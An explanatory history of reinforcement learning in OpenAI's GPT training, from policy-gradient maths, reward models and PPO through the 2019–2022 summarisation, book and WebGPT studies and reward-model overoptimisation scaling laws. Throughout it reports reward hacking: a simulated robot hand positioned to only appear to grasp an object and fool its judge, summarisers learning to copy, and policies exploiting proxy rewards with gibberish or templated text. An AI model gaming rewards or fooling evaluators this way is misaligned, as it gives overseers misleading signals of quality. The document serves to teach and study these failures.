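# Reinforcement learning in the training of GPT models: its history and the reward-based fine-tuning steps

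## What pretraining leaves undone and what reinforcement learning adds

OpenAI has been building GPT models since 2018. They are language models, which are neural networks that generate text, and the company trains each one in stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training and has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a person, a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

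OpenAI used no reinforcement learning in the first GPT models it released, but it now treats the method as routine. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer, "are trained to reason through reinforcement learning".

In this history, the GPT family runs from GPT-1 (2018), which OpenAI first called GPT, through GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020), the GPT-3.5 models and ChatGPT (2022), GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) to GPT-6 (2026). The newest members are the two models in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). The family also includes the o-series, which began with o1 in 2024, despite its name, because OpenAI introduced the reasoning training that its later GPT models also receive with those models.

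### Next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. The model's only operation is to take the tokens so far and give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. As Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) set out in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on GPT-2, the probability of a whole text x with tokens s₁ to sₙ is then a product:

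p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters so that real text gets a high probability. In practice, it maximises the sum of the log probabilities of every token in the training corpus, each given the tokens before it. The correct answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

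This objective teaches more than grammar. OpenAI pretrained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, and some of those pages contain tasks with their solutions. Radford, Wu and colleagues found sentences in which a French phrase is followed by its translation. A model must learn some translation to predict the second half of such a sentence well. GPT-2 could therefore translate, summarise and answer questions to a modest standard without being trained specifically for those tasks. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called it "chameleon-like" because it adapted to the style and content of the preceding text.

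A base model therefore treats a request as a document to continue. OpenAI gave an example in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), using the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 produced a list of similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned with human feedback, replied with a sentence about people going to the moon and sending back pictures. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was looking for a pattern, as though the prompt were text on a random webpage. On a webpage, a line like that could easily come from a teacher's list of exercises and be followed by another exercise, so GPT-3's continuation was reasonable by the standard of its training.

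Users could work around this by writing a document in which the answer they wanted was the likely continuation. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues, who built GPT-3, typically put 10 to 100 solved examples of a task before the unsolved one. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The model's parameters did not change. It already had the knowledge, and the examples made it clearer what sort of document it was continuing.

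Brown and colleagues nevertheless thought that prediction alone would run into limits. Their objective weighted every token equally, regardless of its importance, so it penalized a wrong date in a history answer no more than an unusual adjective. They also argued that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better understood as taking actions towards a goal than as making predictions. The remedies they listed as promising included learning the objective from humans and "fine-tuning with reinforcement learning".

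The difference between a base model and an assistant is somewhat less clear in recent models. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text data and mentioned synthetic examples of instruction following and reasoning, written by other models. It did not break the data down by training stage. If some of those examples were used in pretraining, the base model behind GPT-6 Astra probably answers the moon-landing request more readily than GPT-3 did.

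### GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no reinforcement learning

The original papers leave little doubt that the first three GPT models were trained without reinforcement learning, though popular accounts sometimes describe it as part of GPT training from the beginning.

GPT-1's fine-tuning stage was supervised. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained the network on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for each task on labelled examples. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They added a small output layer that turned the network's final state into a probability for each label, and trained the whole model to maximise the log-probability of the correct one. They also kept training it on next-token prediction as a secondary objective, at half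 weight, because this helped the model generalise and sped up learning. Three passes through the data were enough for most tasks. The method set new records on 9 of 12 benchmarks, but each task needed its own labelled dataset. One of the smaller datasets had 2,490 examples, and the largest had about 550,000.

OpenAI dropped that stage with GPT-2, and Radford, Wu and colleagues tested the model on tasks "without any parameter or architecture modification". OpenAI did mention that it could fine-tune GPT-2 on Amazon reviews to write reviews that match a given star rating, but this is also training on existing text. Brown and colleagues chose not to fine-tune GPT-3 because they wanted to measure what a model could do from the prompt alone, and they left fine-tuning to future work.

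Two things probably explain the confusion. In 2019, OpenAI researchers applied reinforcement learning to GPT-2 in an experiment separate from the model's release. In January 2022, OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default in its API, the service through which developers use its models. After that, a developer who used the default thinking it was GPT-3 was using a model further trained on human feedback.

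### Imitating an answer and scoring an answer

Modern supervised fine-tuning needs no added output layer. Someone writes a good answer to a prompt, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token, just as in pretraining. Training on a few thousand such answers makes a base model much more likely to answer requests.

The approach has weaknesses, though. Somebody has to write each answer, and the model learns to imitate the writer even where the writer was careless. The training signal still treats all tokens alike, which Brown and colleagues criticized in pretraining. The model also learns only to continue human text, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes an error in the second sentence, it has to write the third after a kind of text that the human examples may never have included.

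Reinforcement learning trains a model on text the model itself produces, including its errors. The model is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A rollout is one complete output that the policy produces during training, and the reward is the number that scores it. This training requires only a way to tell better rollouts from worse ones, which is often much easier to supply than a correct answer. For example, many people who could not write a good sonnet can pick the better of two.

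### The policy gradient

Call the policy π and its parameters θ. The aim is to maximise the average reward J, where R(y) is the reward for output y:

J(θ) = Σ π(y) R(y), summed over all possible outputs y

A language model has far too many possible outputs to add up, so the sum has to be estimated from samples. The gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest, is the sum of R(y) ∇π(y). Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), this is also the average of R(y) ∇log π(y) over outputs drawn from the policy itself. Training can therefore draw some rollouts, score them and apply the following update, in which α is a small step size and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward:

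θ ← θ + α (R(y) − b) ∇log π(y)

The update changes the log-probability of an output in proportion to its reward minus the baseline, so outputs that score above the baseline become more likely and those that score below it become less likely. The computer scientist Ronald Williams published this family of methods in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The baseline b does not bias the update as long as it does not depend on which output the policy drew. This is because the probabilities of all outputs always sum to 1, which makes the average of ∇log π(y) zero, and so b times that average is also zero.

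A toy policy based on the moon-landing prompt makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the policy has only two possible outputs. It answers the request with probability 0.3 and lists further requests with probability 0.7, as a base model might if those were the proportions on the web. A single parameter θ, the log of the odds of answering, controls the choice. An answer earns a reward of 1 and a list earns 0. The average reward is then 0.3, which serves as the baseline. For this policy ∇log π is 0.7 for the answer and −0.3 for the list. With a step size of 1, one update works out as follows:

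| Output drawn | Probability of drawing it | Reward minus baseline | Change in θ | New probability of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.49 | 0.41 |
| List of requests | 0.7 | −0.3 | +0.09 | 0.32 |

Both draws make answering more likely, because the update moves the model a long way towards a good output and a short way away from a bad one. The average change is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which is exactly the gradient of the average reward. After ten steps of average size, with the gradient and the baseline recalculated each time, the probability of answering is about 0.80.

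The benefit of the baseline is clearer if the rewards are 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0. The preference between the outputs is the same, but without a baseline, drawing the list now changes θ by −3.0 and drawing the answer changes it by +7.7. The average update is still 0.21, although seven in ten updates are large and in the wrong direction. A baseline of 10.3 returns the updates to the values in the table.

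In the toy problem, a single supervised example of the answer would move θ by 0.7, more than either row of the table, because it pushes θ at full strength in the right direction. The gap is much larger when good answers are rare. If the policy gave a good answer once in a million draws, reinforcement learning would need about a million rollouts to produce one success, while a single demonstration would work at once. This is a good reason to begin with supervised fine-tuning and switch to reinforcement learning afterwards, as OpenAI did in the three-step recipe for InstructGPT.

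Real outputs run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so in the basic rule one reward pushes the probability of every token in the rollout in the same direction, whether or not the token helped. The resulting errors average out only over many rollouts. Because large steps on such a noisy signal can wreck a model, OpenAI turned to PPO, an algorithm that keeps the updates small, and added a KL penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

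### Where the reward comes from

The update rule strengthens whatever scores well, regardless of what the reward measures or whether the designers intended the result, so much of the history of reinforcement learning in GPT models concerns how OpenAI produced the score. OpenAI has drawn on three sources for it.

The first rewards came from human preferences. People compare outputs, and because no one can read every rollout, OpenAI trains a separate reward model to predict which outputs they would prefer. In 2022 OpenAI justified this approach by saying that the problems it hoped to solve were "complex and subjective" and that simple automatic metrics did not fully capture them. For the moon-landing prompt, a person can judge whether a six-year-old would follow the explanation. But the reward also reflects the tastes and blind spots of the people who compared the outputs.

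Training with written rules began with GPT-4. The designers write down what a good response must do, for example that a refusal should not lecture the user, and a second language model grades each rollout against these rules. They can then change the desired behaviour by editing the rules instead of collecting new comparisons, though the result depends on how well the grading model applies them.

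Automatic checks became prominent with the o-series. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. These checks can be run millions of times, and flattery does not affect the result. However, they only work for tasks whose results a program can verify. If the task is to explain the moon landing to a child, a program could check the number of sentences but not whether the child understood the explanation.

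## 2017–2019: Learning a reward from human choices, first with robots and then with GPT-2

OpenAI first used reinforcement learning on a GPT model in 2019. It used a method it had developed in 2017 with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for simulated robots and video games. In this method, the rewards come from a reward model trained on people's choices.

### A backflip from 900 choices

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks that people can judge but cannot easily define, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. To reward a robot for a clean table, a programmer would have to express cleanliness as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a slightly wrong formula could reward the wrong behaviour. A person also could not watch and score the hundreds or thousands of hours of experience that the training requires.

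The team therefore ran three processes side by side. The policy acted in a simulator and trained on scores from a reward model. From time to time, a person compared two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie or skipped the pair. The reward model learned from these choices. As the policy changed, people judged clips of its new behaviour.

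OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 human choices. Making these choices took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It worked, but they found the resulting flip "a lot less elegant".

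On eight standard robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human choices performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 choices each. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, however, training on human choices worked better than training a comparable algorithm on the game's own reward, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car.

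When the researchers collected all the human choices at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it rallied endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) described this as reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The reward model was scoring behaviour unlike anything people had judged, so new comparisons could correct it. In another task, a robot hand learned to move between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it. This fooled the person judging it, and more comparisons through the same camera would probably have made the problem worse. The team added thick lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

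### From choices to scores

The reward model has to turn a record of choices into numbers. Suppose every output has a hidden score r, and the chance that a person picks it is proportional to exp(r). For two outputs A and B,

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Statisticians have known this as the Bradley–Terry model since 1952, and chess federations use nearly the same formula in Elo ratings. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability σ(1) = 0.73. In Elo terms that is a lead of about 174 points. For the video clips, r was the sum of the scores of the individual moments.

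The loss for one comparison is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Training raises the score of the chosen output and lowers the score of the other. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability that the model gave to the rejected output, which is 0.27 if the person picks A, the more likely choice, and 0.73 if the person picks B.

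The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the prediction. Christiano and colleagues fixed the scale by normalising the scores. They also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

### Four continuations from GPT-2

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Two of their four tasks were to continue an excerpt from a novel, one in a positive and happy style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

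Training went as follows:

1. GPT-2 wrote four continuations of each prompt, and a labeller from the contractor Scale AI picked the best. Offering four at once spread the effort of reading the prompt.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices. It was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that gives one score for a whole text.
3. The policy, which also began as a copy of GPT-2, wrote 2 million rollouts. The reward model scored them and PPO updated the policy.
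4. For the main summarisation models, labellers went on judging the policy's latest outputs, and the team retrained the reward model 19 more times along the way.

With four options, the predicted chance that a person picks a given option is exp(r) for that option divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. An output that scores 1.2 against three that score 0.2 has a 48% predicted chance of being picked. The loss is again −log of the predicted probability of the option the person picked, though the formula in the paper lacks the minus sign.

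The policy and the reward model stayed separate networks. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to train one network for both tasks, but could not keep it good at both without overfitting to the labels, because they had at most 60,000 labels for the reward and 2 million rollouts for the policy.

### PPO's clipped objective

The robot experiments had used older algorithms. A month later, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO. The basic policy gradient uses each batch of rollouts for a single update, which is wasteful when rollouts take a lot of time or compute to collect. But repeated updates on the same batch often changed the policy so much that they ruined it. PPO makes several passes over the same batch safer by removing the incentive for large changes to the policy.

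For each token, let q be the probability the updated policy gives it, divided by the probability it had when the policy wrote it. Let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the rollout turned out than expected at that point. An extra output of the network, called the value head, supplies the expectation, so different tokens in a rollout can have different advantages. PPO maximises the average of

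min( q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function limits q to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, or 0.8 and 1.2 with the usual ε of 0.2.

If a token had probability 0.10 and its advantage is +1, raising its probability to 0.12 lifts the objective from 1 to 1.2. At 0.15 the unclipped term is 1.5, but the clipped term is still 1.2, so the minimum stays at 1.2 and the further increase gains nothing. If the advantage is −1 instead and the probability has risen to 0.15 by mistake, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, so the gradient still pushes the probability down. Clipping therefore stops the policy from overshooting in a good direction without weakening the correction of errors.

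Schulman and colleagues compared versions of their algorithm on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with clipping (ε = 0.2) averaged 0.82. The version with no limit on updates averaged −0.39, largely because its trained policy did much worse than a random one on one task.

Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 512 or 1,024 rollouts and made four passes over each batch, so a full run had roughly 2,000 to 4,000 batches. Clipping limits how much the model changes within each batch, but thousands of small changes can still move it far from its starting point.

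### The KL penalty

To limit the total drift, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the continuation, π the policy and ρ the model before reinforcement learning. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from ρ's. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from ρ.

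If a summary scores 1.5 and the policy is 100 times as likely to write it as the original model was, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 100, which is about 4.6. At β = 0.1, the value used for news articles, the penalty is 0.46 and the reward falls to 1.04. At β = 0.03, the value used for Reddit posts, the penalty is 0.14.

The best possible policy under this reward has a simple form:

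π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

It reweights the original model's probabilities by score, so text that the original model would almost never write stays rare unless its score is extremely high.

OpenAI's code charges the penalty token by token and adds the reward model's score at the last token. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a detailed reconstruction of that code, has an example in which the prompt is "usually" and the policy continues with ", he would". With a score of 0.4 and β = 0.15, the starting value in the code for the style tasks, the rewards are:

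| Token | Log probability, original model | Log probability, policy | Difference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.32 | −3.65 | −0.33 | +0.05 |
| he | −5.00 | −5.04 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| would | −3.87 | −3.23 | +0.64 | 0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30 |

The policy has become less likely than the original model to write the comma, which earns a small bonus, and more likely to write "would", which costs 0.10. (Hugging Face's text adds the penalty where it should subtract it. The table follows the formula of Ziegler and colleagues.)

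Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy without the penalty, replacing the human labellers with a classifier they had trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews. The policy soon produced the same string for every excerpt, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such text 99.97% positive, because its training on real reviews had not taught it to give gibberish a low score. A bonus for varied output did not help. This was an extreme case of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

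In the style tasks, labellers judged mood or vividness, and the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats for positive text and 6 for descriptive text (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). A divergence of 10 nats still allows a large change, since a typical continuation from the policy is then about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the original model.

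### Happier stories and copied summaries

In the style tasks, labellers preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 labels to GPT-2's for 88% of excerpts in the positive task and 86% in the descriptive one. In one excerpt, three people approach a constable at a police station counter. GPT-2 had the constable ask whether he could help them, while the trained model wrote, "He smiled at them and waved them in, his eyes twinkling". Models trained on 20,000 labels did no better, and collecting new labels during training made no difference. In 77% of cases, labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to one trained on the review classifier.

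The summarisers had 60,000 labels, and at first sight their results were even better. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to those of a supervised fine-tuned GPT-2 for 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. They even preferred them to the human-written reference summaries, by 96% and 84%. But they liked one alternative better still, which was simply to copy the first three sentences of the text. The model had learned to copy too, as the figures in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) make plain:

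| Model | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

A new sentence is one that does not appear in the source text, and the researchers judged accuracy themselves.

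Labellers had instructions to reject summaries with information that was not in the source, but no instructions about copying. Sentences that GPT-2 copied from the source were usually accurate, so training reinforced copying. The models that paraphrased did it badly, often swapping names or merging sentences into false ones.

Labellers preferred the copies to the reference summaries even though the researchers found the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The researchers' explanation was that labellers wanted to work quickly and could do so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". If so, the summariser succeeded in much the same way as the robot hand, by producing what looked right to someone making a quick check.

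The quality of the Reddit reference summaries may partly explain why labellers chose copied text. One post in the published samples is a long tribute to the singer Emma Blackery, and its reference summary reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The trained model copied four sentences from the post, omitting one word, and a careful labeller could reasonably have preferred that copy to the reference.

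The labels were noisy. Two labellers agreed on the best Reddit summary 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues thought poor data quality had limited their results, and that collecting labels during training had made the quality worse. Labels had to come back within about half an hour, so a careless worker's answers could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. The researchers planned to collect future labels in large batches so they could check each batch before training on it.

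Starting reinforcement learning from the supervised model greatly reduced the copying. But labellers preferred the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% on news. Choosing between the two by their votes would therefore have selected the model that copied more. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers whose choices had trained it. The same caution applies to the style results, although those samples do look happier and more descriptive.

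### The flipped sign

During the project, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. On its own this would probably have produced gibberish, because a reversed total reward, −r + β log(π/ρ), pays the model to move away from natural language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The researchers' description implies that the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, which left

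R = −r − β log(π/ρ)

The policy was therefore learning to write fluent text that labellers would rate as badly as possible. The instructions for the positive-style task told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

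Ziegler and colleagues called the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A reward model trained to score what people want can also be used to find what they most dislike, and the sign of the reward determines which of the two the training produces. The labellers were probably the only people who could have noticed the problem that night. The researchers suggested letting any labeller halt a training run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line.

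### What OpenAI released

For the 2017 method, OpenAI released RL-Teacher, a package with a reward model, an example agent and a web page for giving feedback. For the GPT-2 work, it published code for training reward models and fine-tuning policies, along with some of the human labels. Ecosyste.ms' *lm-human-preferences*, a catalogue page that reproduces the project's documentation, also lists pretrained models. The GPT-2 release did not include code for collecting labels or the 774-million-parameter policies from the main experiments. OpenAI had tested the released code only on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

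By 2023, when Hugging Face tried to repeat the work, some of OpenAI's datasets had been lost or corrupted, and the original code ran only on one hardware set-up. With substitute data, Hugging Face matched the learning curves of OpenAI's code almost exactly on the style tasks, but not on summarization, where a training run took almost four days. The summarization reward went up, but Hugging Face found it hard to reproduce the copying that Ziegler and colleagues had described.

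## 2020–2021: Summaries, books and web answers from GPT-3-sized models

OpenAI's 2019 summarisation models had learned to copy from the source text, which Ziegler and colleagues partly blamed on hurried labelling. Over the next two years, OpenAI applied the method to models of the GPT-3 family and supervised its labellers more closely. It also began training models on tasks that take people much longer to judge, such as summarising a novel. These projects raised the question of how far one can optimise a policy against a reward model before its outputs get worse, which OpenAI researchers measured in 2022.

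### Closer supervision of the labellers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used Reddit posts again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, with models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They kept 123,169 posts whose writers had included a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, which excluded very short reference summaries like the one about Emma Blackery.

Labellers now worked through large batches, with no half-hour deadline. They first did paid practice comparisons, some of which showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before comparing two summaries, they wrote down what each one seemed to mean without looking at the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post might miss. Researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest labellers. On one set of comparisons, where random choice would give 50% agreement, labellers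 agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The team collected 64,832 comparisons and trained the reward model and policy much as in 2019, using PPO and a KL penalty. This time they replaced the value head with a separate network, so that its updates could not damage the policy early in training. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

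Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They preferred summaries from the larger model trained with reinforcement learning about 70% of the time, or about 65% after a correction for length, since reinforcement learning had made the summaries longer. That model also copied slightly less from the posts than the supervised model it started from.

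Labellers still rated the first three sentences of a news article above its reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The researchers checked a sample of 143 judgements and found 20 in which the gap was three points or more. In 13 of these, the reference summary left out a key point, often because it assumed the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information missing from the article. The labellers of 2019 may therefore have chosen copied news sentences for better reasons than the haste Ziegler and colleagues suspected.

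Collecting the preferences took thousands of hours of labelling. Stiennon and colleagues could not say how well a supervised model would have done if people had spent those hours writing good summaries instead, because that comparison was too expensive to make.

### Whole books, one passage at a time

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) tested this on passages from novels, with the same labellers writing and comparing summaries. A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. With twice as many labels, the mix of summaries and comparisons was clearly better. Reinforcement learning therefore helped mainly once supervised fine-tuning had made the model reasonably good. Each comparison also took a third as long as writing a summary.

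The project's main aim was to train a model on a task that people can hardly judge directly. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, while GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once. Wu and colleagues therefore split the work:

1. A program cut the book into passages, and the model summarised each one.
2. The program joined groups of these summaries, and the model summarised each group.
3. This continued until one summary of the whole book remained.

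The model also received earlier summaries from the same level as context for what had happened so far. Labellers judged each summary only against the text it condensed, so they did not have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that a label based on reading the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much. In reinforcement learning, every summary was a separate rollout with its own reward.

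For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 6 out of 7 on more than 5% of its summaries and 5 on more than 15%. Its average score was still well below that of human summaries, and many of its summaries read like lists of events. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and took this as a marriage proposal. A labeller comparing the summary with the same passage could easily have missed the mistake. Training on the higher levels, where the model summarises summaries, brought no clear improvement.

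### WebGPT and best-of-n sampling

Requiring evidence is another way to make long answers easier to judge. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model wrote a command, for example to search Bing, follow a link or quote a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer that cited the passages it had quoted. Most questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

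The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons of answers. Labellers checked whether the cited passages supported each claim. This was easier than researching the question themselves, but each comparison still took about ten minutes. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that this method rewards a model for picking convincing quotations even if they don't represent the evidence fairly.

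After supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, the researchers used the reward model in two ways. They trained the model with PPO, giving it a score at the end of each browsing session. They also used best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers, the reward model scores them all and a program returns the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but each question takes n times as much computation to answer.

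Labellers preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same supervised model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods gave little extra benefit, so the team left reinforcement learning out of its best model. Labellers preferred that model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

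Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons why best-of-n won. It used far more computation per question. Web searches are also unpredictable, and running 64 sessions makes it possible to visit many more pages and then select an answer that turned out well. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from supervised and best-of-n models, so its scores may have been more reliable for these. Best-of-n also needs no tuning, unlike reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied, which reduces the value of drawing 64 of them.

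Best-of-n also stays close to the original model. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the fraction that score below a given answer. Taking the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives the KL divergence from the original model:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 64 this is 3.2 nats. Nakano and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning on their largest model at about 12 nats.

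### Higher scores, worse summaries

Stiennon and colleagues had already tested what happens when a policy drifts much further. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. At first the summaries improved. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted that labellers would prefer the policies' summaries more and more often, but labellers actually preferred them less and less.

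Their two final models were 14 and 18 nats from their starting points. The published examples of over-optimisation come from a policy at about 250 nats. It summarised a tenant's post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It used nearly the same template for a post about learning gymnastics, and it ended most summaries with "pls halp" or similar. Unlike the gibberish of 2019, these summaries still gave the rough gist of the post.

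### A reward model in place of people

Measuring this effect precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which they treated as the true measure of quality.

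One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-n with a small proxy chose these answers:

| n | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so it is an imperfect substitute for a person. Scores on a single question jump around, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score R was

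- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the size of the early gains and β sets how quickly they fade, and both depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

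The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This gives d = α/2β and a gain of α²/4β. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve runs as follows:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sixty-four samples achieve 92% of the possible gain. Going far past the peak is hard because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of samples. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples per question. Nothing similar slows the divergence in reinforcement learning, since each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

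Reinforcement learning diverges much further from the initial model than best-of-n does for the same improvement, but this does not make best-of-n the better method in general. The two methods behaved similarly when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

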